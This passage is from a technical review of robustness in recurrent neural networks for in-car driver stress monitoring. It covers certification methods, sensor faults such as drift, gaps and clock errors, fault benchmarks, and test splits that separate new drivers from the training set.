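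The looseness comes from the gap between the two lines around each tanh. The real value lies on the curve, but the method has to allow for any value between the lines, separately for each unit and time step. The recurrent weights carry this extra width into the next step, where the wider range requires lines that are further apart. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) traces much of the problem to units whose range includes zero. Since tanh bends upward below zero and downward above it, a straight line cannot follow it closely on both sides.

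More units can loosen the bounds because errors that would partly cancel in the real network add up in the bounds. For example, if each of 64 units receives the state of all 64 with random weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and we track only the range of each unit, the ranges can widen by a factor of 6.4 in a single step. Real errors partly cancel, and the spectral radius of such a matrix is only about 0.8, so small errors fade in the long run. Bounding lines capture some of this cancellation, which may be why the ratio in the table hardly rises with the number of units. The certified radius even grew, perhaps because the larger networks separated the digits more clearly.

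Driver monitoring needs longer sequences than these. The 20-second window mentioned above has 80 steps at only 4 samples a second, and it would have thousands for an ECG sampled hundreds of times a second. Engineers can shorten the sequence by giving the network one summary per second, such as the mean heart rate, but a certificate for the network then covers errors in the summaries and not in the raw signal. A small disturbance in the raw ECG can cause a large error in a summary, because the software that detects heartbeats may miss one and measure a much longer interval between beats.

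### Faster and tighter certificates

Later methods keep the same plan but tighten the bounds. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced separate ranges with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each unit as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. If two units depend on the same error term in the same way, that term cancels when we subtract one unit from the other. For one simple recurrent network, the certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. For an LSTM with 32 units, the average running time fell from 46.78 minutes to 2.66.

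*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sped up the search for the planes that bound an LSTM's gates. Its program, PROVER, samples points on the curved surface and finds the closest plane that lies below all of them. It then calculates how far the surface dips below the plane between the sampled points and lowers the plane by that amount, so the bound holds everywhere. It finds the upper plane in the same way.

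The closest planes for each unit do not always give the best result for the whole network, so PROVER can compute five candidate planes for each bound and adjust the mix until the comparison between classes succeeds or it runs out of attempts. On one set of digit classifiers with ε = 0.013, this raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89%. On ten images where only the first of seven slices could contain errors, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with the adjustable mix, and both versions certified larger errors than POPQORN did.

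Sequence length remained the main obstacle to certification. With ε = 0.01 and 32 units, PROVER certified 91% of images when the network read them in four slices but only 63% when it read them in seven. It also certified smaller errors in early slices than in late ones. Ko and colleagues had seen the same pattern in pen strokes and attributed it to the data, since an early point affects the shape of everything drawn after it. Ryou and colleagues attribute it to the method, because looseness in the bounds for an early slice carries through every later step. A small certified radius for the first seconds of a window is therefore weak evidence that the network is especially sensitive to those seconds.

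*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a program that chooses the upper and lower planes together. It minimises a combination of the volume between them and a measure of the enclosed shape's surface area. On images of digits split into four slices, with ε = 0.012, DeepPrism certified 83% of the images for an LSTM with 32 units, compared with 45% for PROVER with single planes. With seven slices, the figures were 53% and 14%. DeepPrism took about a fifth longer than PROVER with four slices and an eighth longer with seven.

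The gains on speech were much smaller. With the loudest disturbance tested, DeepPrism certified 72% of recordings of spoken digits and PROVER certified 70%. The advantage also shrank on images of digits when both programs combined several planes for each bound. Using more planes helped more than choosing them better. At ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 18% of the images when it split each range into two triangles and 64% when it used 16 rectangles, which took about 2.7 times as long.

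Lin and Hong spend extra computing time only on windows that POPQORN fails to certify. Their method, abstraction refinement, picks a unit whose range includes zero and splits the range in two. Each half needs its own proof, but the lines that bound tanh fit more closely in each. In their illustration, the predicted class's lowest possible score is 0.18 and its rival's highest is 0.21, so the first proof fails. After the split, these bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so both proofs succeed, and together they cover every case.

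Each split can double the number of proofs, so the method starts with the units estimated to influence the result most. It also works through the units in time order, because a tighter range at an early step tightens the ranges at all later steps.

Refinement was tested on 50 samples per network. For each sample, ε was raised in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds could no longer certify the sample, and refinement was then tried at that ε. For tanh networks with 16 units that read small colour images, refinement certified 35 of 50 samples with 8 steps and 16 of 50 with 32 steps. With 64 units, the counts were 30 and 4. A success may increase the certified radius by only 0.001, so these counts overstate the practical gain. Refinement always took longer than computing POPQORN's bounds alone, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of splits.

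The longest sequences in that study were pen strokes with 45 steps. At this length, refinement succeeded for only one of the 50 samples for tanh networks with 128 units. These methods also analyse a fixed number of steps, but a monitor that never resets its state has no fixed window. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) addresses interval bounds for inputs of unlimited length.

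Engineers can also train a network to have larger certified radii. Certified training does this by including the computed worst-case bounds in the loss, whereas adversarial training uses only the attacks that an algorithm finds. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), certified training reduces accuracy on clean inputs, so developers usually combine the worst-case loss with the ordinary one. For a driver monitor, the drop in accuracy could outweigh the benefit if the certified errors are much smaller than those that sensors produce in a car.

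### Tests on movement and body signals

There are no published results for any of the four later methods on heart, skin or breathing signals. Du and colleagues used images, text and web addresses, Lin and colleagues used images, speech and text, and Lin and Hong used images and pen strokes. PROVER was tested on the closest data, a set of body movements called HAPT. An LSTM with four layers of 256 units recognised six activities with 88% accuracy from acceleration and rotation recorded 50 times a second. PROVER could certify some of the LSTM's predictions, so it can handle a network large enough for driver monitoring. But movement signals differ from slowly drifting skin conductance, and the inputs covered only a few seconds.

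In PROVER's speech tests, Ryou and colleagues extended the proof to raw audio by covering the steps that convert sound into measures of energy at different frequencies. When they bounded two of these steps with plain ranges instead of lines, the share of certified recordings fell from 70% to 20% at a moderate level of disturbance. A certificate for raw ECG would need similarly tight bounds for filtering and beat detection. Beat detection would be especially difficult to bound because its output jumps when a beat appears or disappears.

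POPQORN has had one small test on body signals. As part of the TEACHING project, Bacciu and colleagues trained three simple recurrent networks on WESAD, the laboratory dataset used for the project's demonstrator, and computed the radius for 50 samples per network.

| Units | Test accuracy | Smallest radius | Mean radius | Largest radius | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.0014 | 0.0890 | 0.2717 | 0.0717 |
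| 128 | 0.86 | 0.0008 | 0.0022 | 0.0079 | 0.0014 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.0031 | 0.0353 | 0.1361 | 0.0334 |

Bacciu and colleagues point out that the network with the largest mean radius was also the least accurate. The other two networks do not show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the one with 256 units was more accurate than the one with 128 and had a mean radius 16 times as large. Robustness therefore did not fall steadily with size. With one trained network of each size, the differences could be due to chance in training, since two networks of the same size can end up with quite different weights.

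The ranking also depends on whether the networks are compared by mean or minimum radius. The 64-unit network has the largest mean radius, but the 256-unit network has the largest minimum radius, more than twice that of the smallest network. For safety, the weakest samples matter more than the average. An error of 0.05 is well below the 64-unit network's mean radius but about 36 times the radius of its weakest sample. A more useful summary would be the share of samples certified at an ε that matches the sensor's measured error. Ryou et al. and Lin et al. both report the share certified at a stated ε.

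The paper describes the radii as the amount of noise needed to craft an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. However, POPQORN computes a guaranteed lower limit on that amount. On the digit networks in the earlier table, successful attacks needed errors 13 to 38 times as large as the certified radius. The 128-unit network may therefore be less fragile than it looks, because part of its low score may come from loose bounds. Running an attack on the same 50 samples would help to separate the effect of loose bounds from real fragility.

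We cannot convert the radii into physical units because the paper does not give the norm, the scaling of the signals or the length of the windows. If the researchers scaled each signal to a standard deviation of 1, and skin conductance varied with a standard deviation of 2 microsiemens, a radius of 0.0890 would correspond to about 0.18 microsiemens. With a different scaling, the same radius could correspond to a trivial error or a large one. Bacciu and colleagues call the evaluation very preliminary and advise using the values only to compare models.

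The proposed method, which goes further than the experiment, would draw three zones around each sample, in which the network's accuracy stays above, for example, 95%, 80% and 50%, and average the size of each zone over many samples. POPQORN cannot measure these zones because it can only prove that the class never changes within a radius. Engineers would have to estimate them statistically by testing many altered samples, which gives no guarantee.

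### Certificates that do not protect the class

Some certificates limit only how much an input error can change the network's output. They use a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that an input error of size ε changes the output by at most L times ε. To show that the predicted class stays the same, engineers must also compare this change with the gap between that class's score and the others. If the predicted class scores at least 0.5 points higher than every other class, and L is 10 for each of these score differences, errors below 0.05 cannot change the prediction.

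A certificate that omits this comparison can be useless in practice. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) examined networks that use brain signals recorded from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to recognise which movement a person is imagining. For the network EEGNet, a limit on output movement held for all nine participants at ε = 0.25, yet an attack of the same size reduced its accuracy by 25.7%. The limit was mathematically correct but loose, and it allowed changes larger than the lead of the predicted class. POPQORN compares the class scores directly, so a valid POPQORN certificate rules out this failure for the window it covers.

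EEGNet is not a recurrent network, and the study estimated L by multiplying the limits of its layers, which tends to greatly overestimate it. Tighter estimates exist for recurrent networks. For the water-tank networks of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, the certified L was about 1% above the highest sensitivity they could find in short sequences and about 30% above it in long ones. Even with an estimate this tight, a stress classifier would still need the comparison with the predicted class's lead.

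### Why a certificate says little about a new driver

A certificate covers only inputs close to one recorded window. A new driver's signals differ from the recorded ones by much more than a small sensor error. Suppose the WESAD signals have a standard deviation of 1, equal to 10 heartbeats a minute, and a new driver's heart rate is 20 beats a minute higher than in a certified window. The difference is then 2 at every step, which is 22 times the mean radius of the 64-unit network and about 900 times that of the 128-unit network. The timing of each rise and fall will differ too, so even a driver with a similar average heart rate is unlikely to produce a window inside a certified region.

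A window with 80 steps and two signals consists of 160 numbers, so certifying small regions around even millions of recorded windows would leave almost all possible windows uncovered. The share of certified windows is evidence of robustness only for people and conditions similar to those in the sample. If all the windows come from 15 people in a laboratory, a high share is little evidence of robustness for a sixteenth person on a motorway.

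Under concept shift, a certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. If a calm driver and a strained one produce nearly the same signal window, the certificate proves that the network gives both the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. Adding each driver's resting heart rate as an input could separate the two, but the certificate would then also have to cover errors in that value.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) aims to guarantee robustness to more realistic changes than small errors around a sample. For driver monitoring, engineers would first need a mathematical description of how signals differ between people, for example in resting heart rate and in the strength and delay of the sweat response. The proof would then hold for drivers who fit the description, but engineers would need data from a particular driver to check whether that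 driver fits it.

A car could also compute a certified radius for each new window while driving, since the calculation needs no correct label. A very small radius would mean that a slight sensor error might change the answer. A large radius would not show that the answer is right, because a network can assign a high score to the wrong class for signals unlike any in its training data. A monitor that starts a new window every second would also have to finish each calculation in about a second on the car's own computer, but PROVER needed at least 65 seconds per image for an LSTM with seven steps.

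## Sensor noise, faults and missing data

A robustness certificate covers every pattern of input error up to a small size. Sensor errors in a car are often much larger, but they follow a few familiar patterns: a hand leaves an electrode, sunlight washes out a camera image, or a clock runs slow. Engineers can simulate these faults and measure how much accuracy a network loses. These tests don't guarantee robustness to other faults, but they can include disturbances far larger than any certificate covers.

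### How driving corrupts body signals

Warnecke, Ganapathy and colleagues (2022), in *Printed and Flexible ECG Electrodes Attached to the Steering Wheel*, fitted thin electrodes to the lower half of a steering wheel and compared their signal with a chest ECG while 19 people drove on real roads. The wheel signal was usable 42% of the time in the city, 47% on the highway and 48% on rural roads (the average of about 46% mentioned earlier). Even in a parked car, with the engine on and the participants moving the wheel, only 56% was usable, so traffic and road vibration explain only part of the loss. The researchers rejected stretches in which the interval between heartbeats changed by more than 0.08 seconds, which removes false beats but may also remove some real changes in rhythm.

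*Smart Steering Wheel Prototype for In-Vehicle Vital Sign Monitoring* describes a wheel with two dry electrodes that picked up all 81 heartbeats in a one-minute laboratory test. On a country road, the only test driver lost contact when signalling a turn and several times while turning the car around. The gaps coincided with manoeuvres, when the driver's workload may also be higher, rather than occurring at random. A pulse sensor under the thumb was even more easily disturbed, as slight thumb movements distorted or interrupted its signal and at times made the heart rate unreliable.

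Results from a stationary sensor can be much too optimistic. Maleki Varnosfaderani and colleagues list a system that estimates blood pressure from the ECG and the pulse wave with a mean error of only −1.30 mmHg in 92 people, but its developers tested it on a steering wheel that did not move. *Non-Invasive Detection of Respiration and Heart Rate with a Vehicle Seat Sensor* reports laboratory estimates at rest that were mostly within 15 heartbeats and 4 breaths a minute of a reference. An error of 15 beats a minute is already large for detecting signs of stress.

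A camera can measure the pulse because each heartbeat very slightly changes the brightness of facial skin. A typical camera stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255. Once sunlight pushes a pixel to 255, that pixel no longer records the pulse, and no later processing can restore the signal.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 48 drivers on real roads in Shenzhen and Qingdao for *Optimize-at-Capture*. With the camera's automatic exposure, heart rate estimates were off by an average of 14.1 beats per minute, and only 24.9% were within 5 beats per minute of the chest ECG. Automatic exposure brightens the picture to suit the dark cabin, which overexposes the face. The average error was 16.1 beats per minute in sunshine and 10.9 under cloud or rain.

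One remedy was a controller that takes one short and one long exposure, calculates how the face's brightness depends on exposure time, and sets the exposure of a third picture accordingly. The average error fell to 7.79 beats, and 57.2% of the estimates were within 5 beats. At dusk in heavy rain, however, the automatic mode did better. The controller needs three pictures per cycle, which limits each exposure to about 22 milliseconds, while the automatic mode could use 67 milliseconds.

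Movement and driving both increase the error in heart rates estimated from video. *Camera-based Vital Sign Detection in Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Learning* (Koutsakis and Zelvyte, 2024) tested several methods on videos of passengers in a parked and a moving car. The table shows the average heart-rate error, in beats per minute, for PhysNet, the most accurate network.

| Passenger's movement | Parked in a garage | Driving |
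|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.35 | 4.37 |
| Small | 1.96 | 5.80 |
| Large | 5.43 | 7.04 |

Driving raised the error more than twelvefold for a passenger sitting still. Light and vibration changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Koutsakis and Zelvyte also had to exclude recordings in which the reference pulse sensor produced long runs of zeros.

If 10 beats a minute equal one standard deviation, as assumed in the previous section, an error of 14.1 beats a minute is about 16 times the largest mean certified radius in the TEACHING test.

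Other errors build up slowly. Moist skin under an electrode, for example, causes an offset that accumulates in a recurrent network. Clocks also drift apart. The pulse sensor in the steering-wheel prototype had a nominal rate of 100 samples a second but delivered about 99.4. Software that relied on the nominal rate would misplace the pulse signal by 0.36 seconds after one minute and almost 11 seconds after half an hour. The pulse reaches the hand roughly a fifth of a second after the heartbeat, so a system that measures this delay would be badly wrong in less than a minute.

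### A test with eight simulated faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) introduces SensorFault-Bench, a standard test based on common sensor faults. Each network receives 96 hours of readings from several sensors and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours. The test adds faults only to the input and leaves the values to be forecast unchanged, so any additional error comes from the faults.

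| Fault | Effect on the readings | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Weaker rises and falls | A quarter of the normal amplitude |
| Noise | A random error at every step | A standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | A single extreme reading | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Part of the signal runs too slowly | Stretched fivefold |
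| Time compression | Part of the signal runs too fast, then holds its last value | Compressed to a tenth |
| Stuck sensor | The reading freezes | The whole window |
| Missing data | A gap in all channels | Half the window |

Most of these faults have a counterpart in a driver monitor. Moist skin causes drift, a loosening electrode can weaken the signal, and a thumb movement can cause a spike. A clock that runs at the wrong speed stretches or compresses the recording. When a hand leaves the wheel, the ECG is missing. In this test, a gap in the ECG also affects the other sensors, which need not happen in a car.

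The severity of each fault ranges from 0 (an intact signal) to 1 (the setting in the table). The test draws a random severity for each window and averages the errors. Testing only at severity 1 would not distinguish a network that fails under slight noise from one that fails only under heavy noise. For faults that affect individual sensors, a higher severity also increases the number of faulty sensors, up to half of them.

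The main measure is the degradation ratio:

degradation ratio = mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error on clean data

A ratio of 1 means the fault does no harm. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 2 means the typical error has grown by a factor of about 1.4. For a stress classifier, engineers could use the share of misclassified windows instead of the squared error.

Windmann and colleagues calculate the ratio for each of the eight faults and report the highest, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if a network has a ratio of 1 for seven faults and 5 for a loose electrode, its average is only 1.5, but the ratio of 5 applies when a driver's electrode comes loose.

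The worst ratio can also mislead, because it is easier to keep low when the clean error is high. Suppose one network's error rises from 0.2 to 0.4 under its worst fault and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The first network has a ratio of 2 and the second has a ratio of 1.2, but the first is more accurate during the fault. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error and the error under the worst fault beside the ratio.

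### How the GRU compared with other networks

The four datasets contain hourly readings of air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic near San Francisco. The GRU, the only recurrent network in the comparison, did best on the first two datasets, where the task was to forecast a single quantity.

On the wind-turbine data, the GRU had the lowest degradation ratio and the lowest error under the worst fault, although two other networks were slightly more accurate on clean data. On the air-quality data, the GRU had the lowest error on clean inputs and under the worst fault. TSMixer, a simpler network without recurrence, had a lower degradation ratio on the air-quality data, but its clean error was 0.359, compared with 0.281 for the GRU.

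The results were less favourable when the networks had to forecast every sensor. On the transformer data, the GRU again had the lowest ratio, but its clean error was 0.664, compared with 0.431 for PatchTST, a transformer network. DLinear, a linear model, had the lowest error under the worst fault. On the traffic data, the GRU's clean error was 0.726 and PatchTST's was 0.453.

Clean error was a poor basis for choosing a network on the traffic data. PatchTST was the most accurate network when the sensors worked, but it had the second-highest degradation ratio. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had a clean error about 27% higher than PatchTST's, but its errors under its worst fault were smaller.

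Chronos-2 is a foundation model, trained on many kinds of time series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. On the air-quality data, it was no more accurate than a rule that repeats the last reading, and on the wind-turbine data it was less accurate. Its low degradation ratios on these two datasets are therefore little evidence of robustness. On the transformer and traffic data, where its error on clean data was more competitive, it had the highest degradation ratio of all.

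Recurrent networks also did well in an earlier benchmark. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine types of network on six industrial datasets and scored each for robustness, where 1 means no loss of performance under any fault. The LSTM scored 0.64 and the GRU 0.59. DLinear had the lowest error on clean test data but also the lowest robustness score, 0.28.

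The researchers suggest that recurrent networks rely more on recent readings and so tolerate faults earlier in the window. That fits how errors fade from a hidden state, but high error on clean data may also have helped. The LSTM's error on clean data was 0.50, almost twice DLinear's 0.26, so a fault of the same size added proportionally less to it. The scores varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the LSTM.

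In SensorFault-Bench, the most harmful type of fault depended on the task. Wrong values, especially noise, did the most damage on the two datasets with a single target, while stuck or missing readings did the most on the other two. Windmann and colleagues then had the models predict only oil temperature from the electrical transformer data, while keeping all the input sensors. Wrong values now did the most damage for all seven models in the 96-hour forecasts. In the 6-hour forecasts, they did the most damage for DLinear, as before, and for six other models.

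 A driver monitor that estimates only stress might likewise be more sensitive to wrong values than to gaps.

That inference is uncertain, because none of the four datasets contains body signals or comes from a car. Hourly readings of traffic or temperature follow a daily cycle, which helps a network fill in missing values, while stress during a half-hour drive has no such cycle. The benchmark also applies one fault at a time, whereas a pothole can shake a camera, loosen the driver's grip and startle the driver all at once. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) extends fault testing to virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings, as a stress estimator does.

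### Signals that fall out of step

Timing errors harmed performance far more than noise in a test on car data. Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, trained three networks to recognise whether a person or one of three automated systems was driving. The inputs were signals such as speed, steering angle and brake lights. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and gives each class equal weight. A perfect score is 1, and each pair of numbers shows the scores at the mildest and strongest settings.

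| Corruption | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Noise and drift | 0.856 to 0.805 | 0.855 to 0.810 | 0.865 to 0.820 |
| Joint errors in related signals | 0.797 to 0.780 | 0.797 to 0.781 | 0.800 to 0.784 |
| Time misalignment | 0.497 to 0.437 | 0.502 to 0.431 | 0.527 to 0.461 |
| Frozen or flipped on/off signals | 0.901 to 0.869 | 0.891 to 0.854 | 0.904 to 0.870 |

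Misalignment shifts continuous signals such as speed and steering forwards or backwards in time, as happens when messages arrive a step or two late. Even the mildest shift reduced performance much more than the strongest noise did. The choice of network had little effect by comparison.

Part of this collapse may be specific to the task. Each of the three automated systems was recorded in a separate dataset, so the networks may have relied on the timing of the recording equipment, which misalignment would disrupt, as well as on how each car drove. Shrestha and Papadopoulos also trained networks on the same kinds of corruption, but it is unclear whether the scores in the table come from those networks. If so, even training on misaligned signals did not prevent the collapse.

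In *Time-Shift Robustness Evaluation for Applications Using Artificial Intelligence*, Severin, Keil and colleagues (2024) predicted truck drivers' stress from a smartwatch, an ECG heart-rate sensor, driving data and a weather service. They shifted the data from these sources in time by increasing amounts to find the features most prone to error. They also proposed a standard way for developers to document such weaknesses.

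The effect of a time shift should depend on how fast the signal changes. If heart rate data arrive ten seconds late, a change in heart rate may look like a response to the wrong traffic event, although a network that averages over several minutes would hardly be affected.

### Missing heartbeats

In *Impact of Missing Inter-Beat Intervals on Heart Rate Variability Features*, Styanidis, Lourenço and colleagues tested how gaps in the heartbeat record affect drowsiness detection. They split chest ECG recordings of 20 people in driving simulators into two-minute windows. They then deleted 15% or 30% of the intervals between heartbeats in each window, at random or in consecutive blocks. Three non-recurrent classifiers used eight summary features to label the driver as alert or drowsy.

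A random forest was 78.8% accurate with complete data when the test windows came from people who were also in the training data. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% after the random deletion of 30% of the intervals and to 75.9% after deletion in blocks. For new drivers, the corresponding figures were 56.3%, 53.9% and 57.4%. Gaps made little difference to new drivers' results, but accuracy for them was already close to chance for two classes.

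The experiment by Styanidis and colleagues only weakly supports their conclusion that a system with one-minute windows would still be reliable if up to 20 seconds were missing. They deleted the same share of intervals from every window, apparently including those used for training, so the classifiers did not face an unexpected loss of data. They also left out frequency-based measures of heart rate variability, which gaps distort. The steering-wheel electrodes of Warnecke and colleagues lost the signal for more than half of the driving time, well above the 30% deleted in this experiment.

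Deleting an interval between heartbeats distorts measured heart rate variability less than missing a beat does. When software overlooks a beat, it merges two intervals into one twice as long. In a two-minute window with a heart rate of 60 beats a minute and intervals that vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, a single overlooked beat raises the standard deviation to about 104 milliseconds, so heart rate variability seems to double. Deleting one ordinary interval would hardly change the standard deviation.

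Gaps could be a bigger problem for a recurrent network that reads the intervals in order. If the software closes a gap, the readings before and after it become adjacent, and the network's input doesn't show that time has passed. If the software fills the gap with the last value, the heartbeat appears perfectly regular. Engineers can add an input that marks missing readings, but the network then needs training examples with realistic gaps.

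### Ordinary noise and worst-case attacks

Random noise usually does less damage than an attack of the same size, but sensor noise can be much larger than the attacks researchers study. Bindra, whose EEG study appeared in the previous section, also tested the network EEGNet with plausible disturbances. On clean recordings, EEGNet recognised the imagined movement 59.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

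Random noise lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points at a severity of 0.1 and by 30.9 points at a severity of 0.5. Dropping channels at a severity of 0.5 lowered it by 28.7 points, and halving the signal's amplitude lowered it by 29.6. A network can therefore fail without an attacker. The attack with ε = 0.25 lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, less than the noise at a severity of 0.5, but the study does not put noise and attacks on a common scale, so it is unclear which is worse at equal size.

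The stronger attack (ε = 0.5) reduced accuracy to about 17%, below chance, while strong noise reduced it to 28.5%, close to chance. An attack steers the network towards a wrong answer instead of hiding the information in the signal, as noise does. This difference matters for a driver monitor because software may be able to detect and disregard a noisy signal.

Shifting the EEG by 32 time steps reduced performance by only 1.7 points. The shift presumably moved all channels together, which would have preserved their relative timing, unlike the misalignment in the driving data. Bindra applied all these disturbances after the software had cleaned and scaled the signals, so they only approximate electrode faults. EEGNet is also not recurrent, and the participants were not in a car.

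### Training for faulty sensors

Windmann and colleagues also used SensorFault-Bench to test protective methods. They compared each network with and without a single method, then averaged the differences across the types of network. This pairing prevents a method from looking good merely because it was tested on a better network.

Adversarial training prepares a network for worst-case errors in its input. For each training window, an algorithm repeatedly changes the readings in the direction that most increases the network's prediction error, keeping the total change within a set radius. The network then trains on the altered window with the original correct answer. Randomized training uses random changes instead. These two methods reduced the degradation ratio most on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where wrong values were the main problem. Neither creates long gaps or frozen readings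 during training, so there is little reason to expect them to help as much with those faults.

On the traffic data, where gaps and frozen readings did the most damage, adversarial training reduced both the clean error and the error under the worst fault. The degradation ratio still rose because the clean error fell by a larger proportion, so an engineer who looked only at the ratio would have rejected an improvement.

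Fault augmentation trains the network on windows with simulated sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues used seven fault types that were similar but not identical to the eight test faults, so that the tests would show whether the networks could handle unfamiliar faults. The method consistently lowered the ratio on the traffic data. On the air-quality and wind-turbine data, it helped in some training runs and hurt in others. Training with random pulses had a similarly mixed effect in the water-tank experiment.

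Averaging the forecasts of several networks in an ensemble lowered both the clean error and the error under the worst fault on all four datasets. The largest drop in worst-fault error was 0.037, on the traffic data. The ratio changed little, ranging from an increase of 0.007 to a decrease of 0.023, so ensembles made the forecasts better overall without making them much less sensitive to faults. Ensembles also multiply the computation, which matters on a car's own computer.

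Reversible instance normalization (RevIN) is meant for signals whose level and range change over time. It subtracts each window's mean from the readings, divides the result by the window's standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the forecast. The table shows its average effect, where a positive number means that performance got worse.

| Dataset | Clean error | Degradation ratio | Error under the worst fault |
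|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | +0.005 | +0.053 | +0.025 |
| Wind turbine | −0.001 | +0.110 | +0.037 |
| Transformer | −0.045 | +0.124 | +0.010 |
| Traffic | −0.063 | +0.267 | +0.071 |

RevIN raised the degradation ratio on all four datasets in each of three training runs. It also reduced the clean error on the transformer and traffic data, so a developer who tested only with intact sensors would have adopted it.

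A likely reason is that a fault also distorts the mean and standard deviation used for normalization. In a window of 96 readings with a standard deviation of 1, a spike of 7.5 raises the standard deviation to about 1.26, so normalization shrinks the other readings by a fifth. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset from the input, but reversing the normalization adds the full offset back to the forecast.

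A stress classifier would not have this second problem, because it has no forecast to convert back. Normalizing each window would remove a constant sensor offset for good, but it would also remove a lasting rise in the driver's skin conductance, and a spike would still distort the rest of the window. Tests with body signals are therefore needed to determine whether normalization helps a stress classifier overall.

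Some evidence supports adversarial training on physiological signals. *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) reports that every model that used heart rate variability to detect drowsiness was vulnerable to altered inputs. Adversarial training preserved much more of their performance, especially for a boosted ensemble of decision trees. But the study altered summary features, so its results may not apply to the raw signal from a slipping electrode.

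Another approach is pretraining, an initial round of training on a more general task. *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make a network's internal representation robust to sensor failures. Windmann and colleagues describe the application as predicting and controlling vehicle dynamics. A network can often infer a missing reading of a car's motion from the other sensors, because their readings partly duplicate one another. For example, speed and steering angle largely determine how fast the car turns. Body signals are less redundant. ECG and PPG both contain the heart rate and can partly replace each other, but neither can replace a lost skin-conductance signal.

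## Drivers the network has not seen

Even when every sensor works, a network can make errors on drivers whose bodies respond differently from those of the people in its training data. Many such drivers will use a car once it is on sale, because the manufacturer cannot record every customer in advance. Published accuracy figures often don't measure these errors, because many studies test a network on the same people who supplied its training data.

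### How people differ

Suppose driver A's heart rate rises from 58 beats a minute at rest to 72 under stress, while driver B's rises from 76 to 92. A network trained only on A might learn a threshold of 65, halfway between A's two values. It would then classify B as stressed even at rest.

Adding B's recordings to the training data would not solve this problem, which is a case of concept shift. B's heart beats faster at rest than A's does under stress, so any threshold low enough to detect A's stress also flags B at rest. With heart rate alone, the best single threshold classifies three of the four cases correctly.

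The two drivers look more alike if we measure the rise from rest, which is 14 beats per minute for A and 16 for B. A limit of 7 beats per minute above the resting rate would classify both correctly, but the network then needs each driver's resting rate. A recurrent network that resets its hidden state every 30 seconds can detect the rise only in windows that contain it. In later windows A's heart rate is steady at 72, and the network can't tell from the heart rate alone that this is high for A.

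The size of the stress response also varies between drivers. Driver C, whose heart rate rises only from 70 to 74 under stress, would never reach the 7-beat limit. C's skin conductance might double at the same moment, but a network that had learned to rely on heart rate would miss the stress.

Real differences between drivers can be large. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, give 2 to 20 microsiemens as the typical range of average skin conductance. After a stimulus, conductance takes about 1 to 3 seconds to rise and 2 to 10 seconds to fall halfway back. Peña, Vásquez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond “One-Size-Fits-All”*, recorded 30 people in a driving simulator and used an algorithm to group them by their signals and by whether their hands were on the wheel. Most people in one of the two resulting groups had low skin conductance, while those in the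 other had higher conductance and differed widely in heart rhythm.

### What a test split can show

Researchers can set aside test data in three ways, and each answers a different question.

| Test data | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random windows from the drives used for training | Does the network recognise moments close to those it trained on? |
| Whole drives or days, from people in the training data | Will it work for the same person next time? |
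| All recordings of people not in the training data | Will it work for a new driver? |

Testing on random windows gives the most optimistic results, especially when windows overlap. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* that two successive windows of length L that start a time s apart share (L − s)/L of their data. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues used 30-second windows that started every 3 seconds, so successive windows shared 90% of their data.

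If a random split puts the windows from 57 to 87 seconds and from 63 to 93 seconds in the training set, the network has already trained on every reading in a test window from 60 to 90 seconds. The overlapping windows usually have the same label too, so the network can score well by matching test windows to near-copies in the training set.

Windows that don't overlap can still resemble each other because they share the same stretch of road, cabin temperature and electrode contact. Slow drift, like that in the simulator study by Avramidis and colleagues, also indicates when a window was recorded.

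A random split also lets the network identify the driver. If A and B are both in the training data, the network could recognise each by the shape of the pulse wave and apply a threshold of 65 to A and 84 to B. These thresholds would work well in the test but would not help with driver C.

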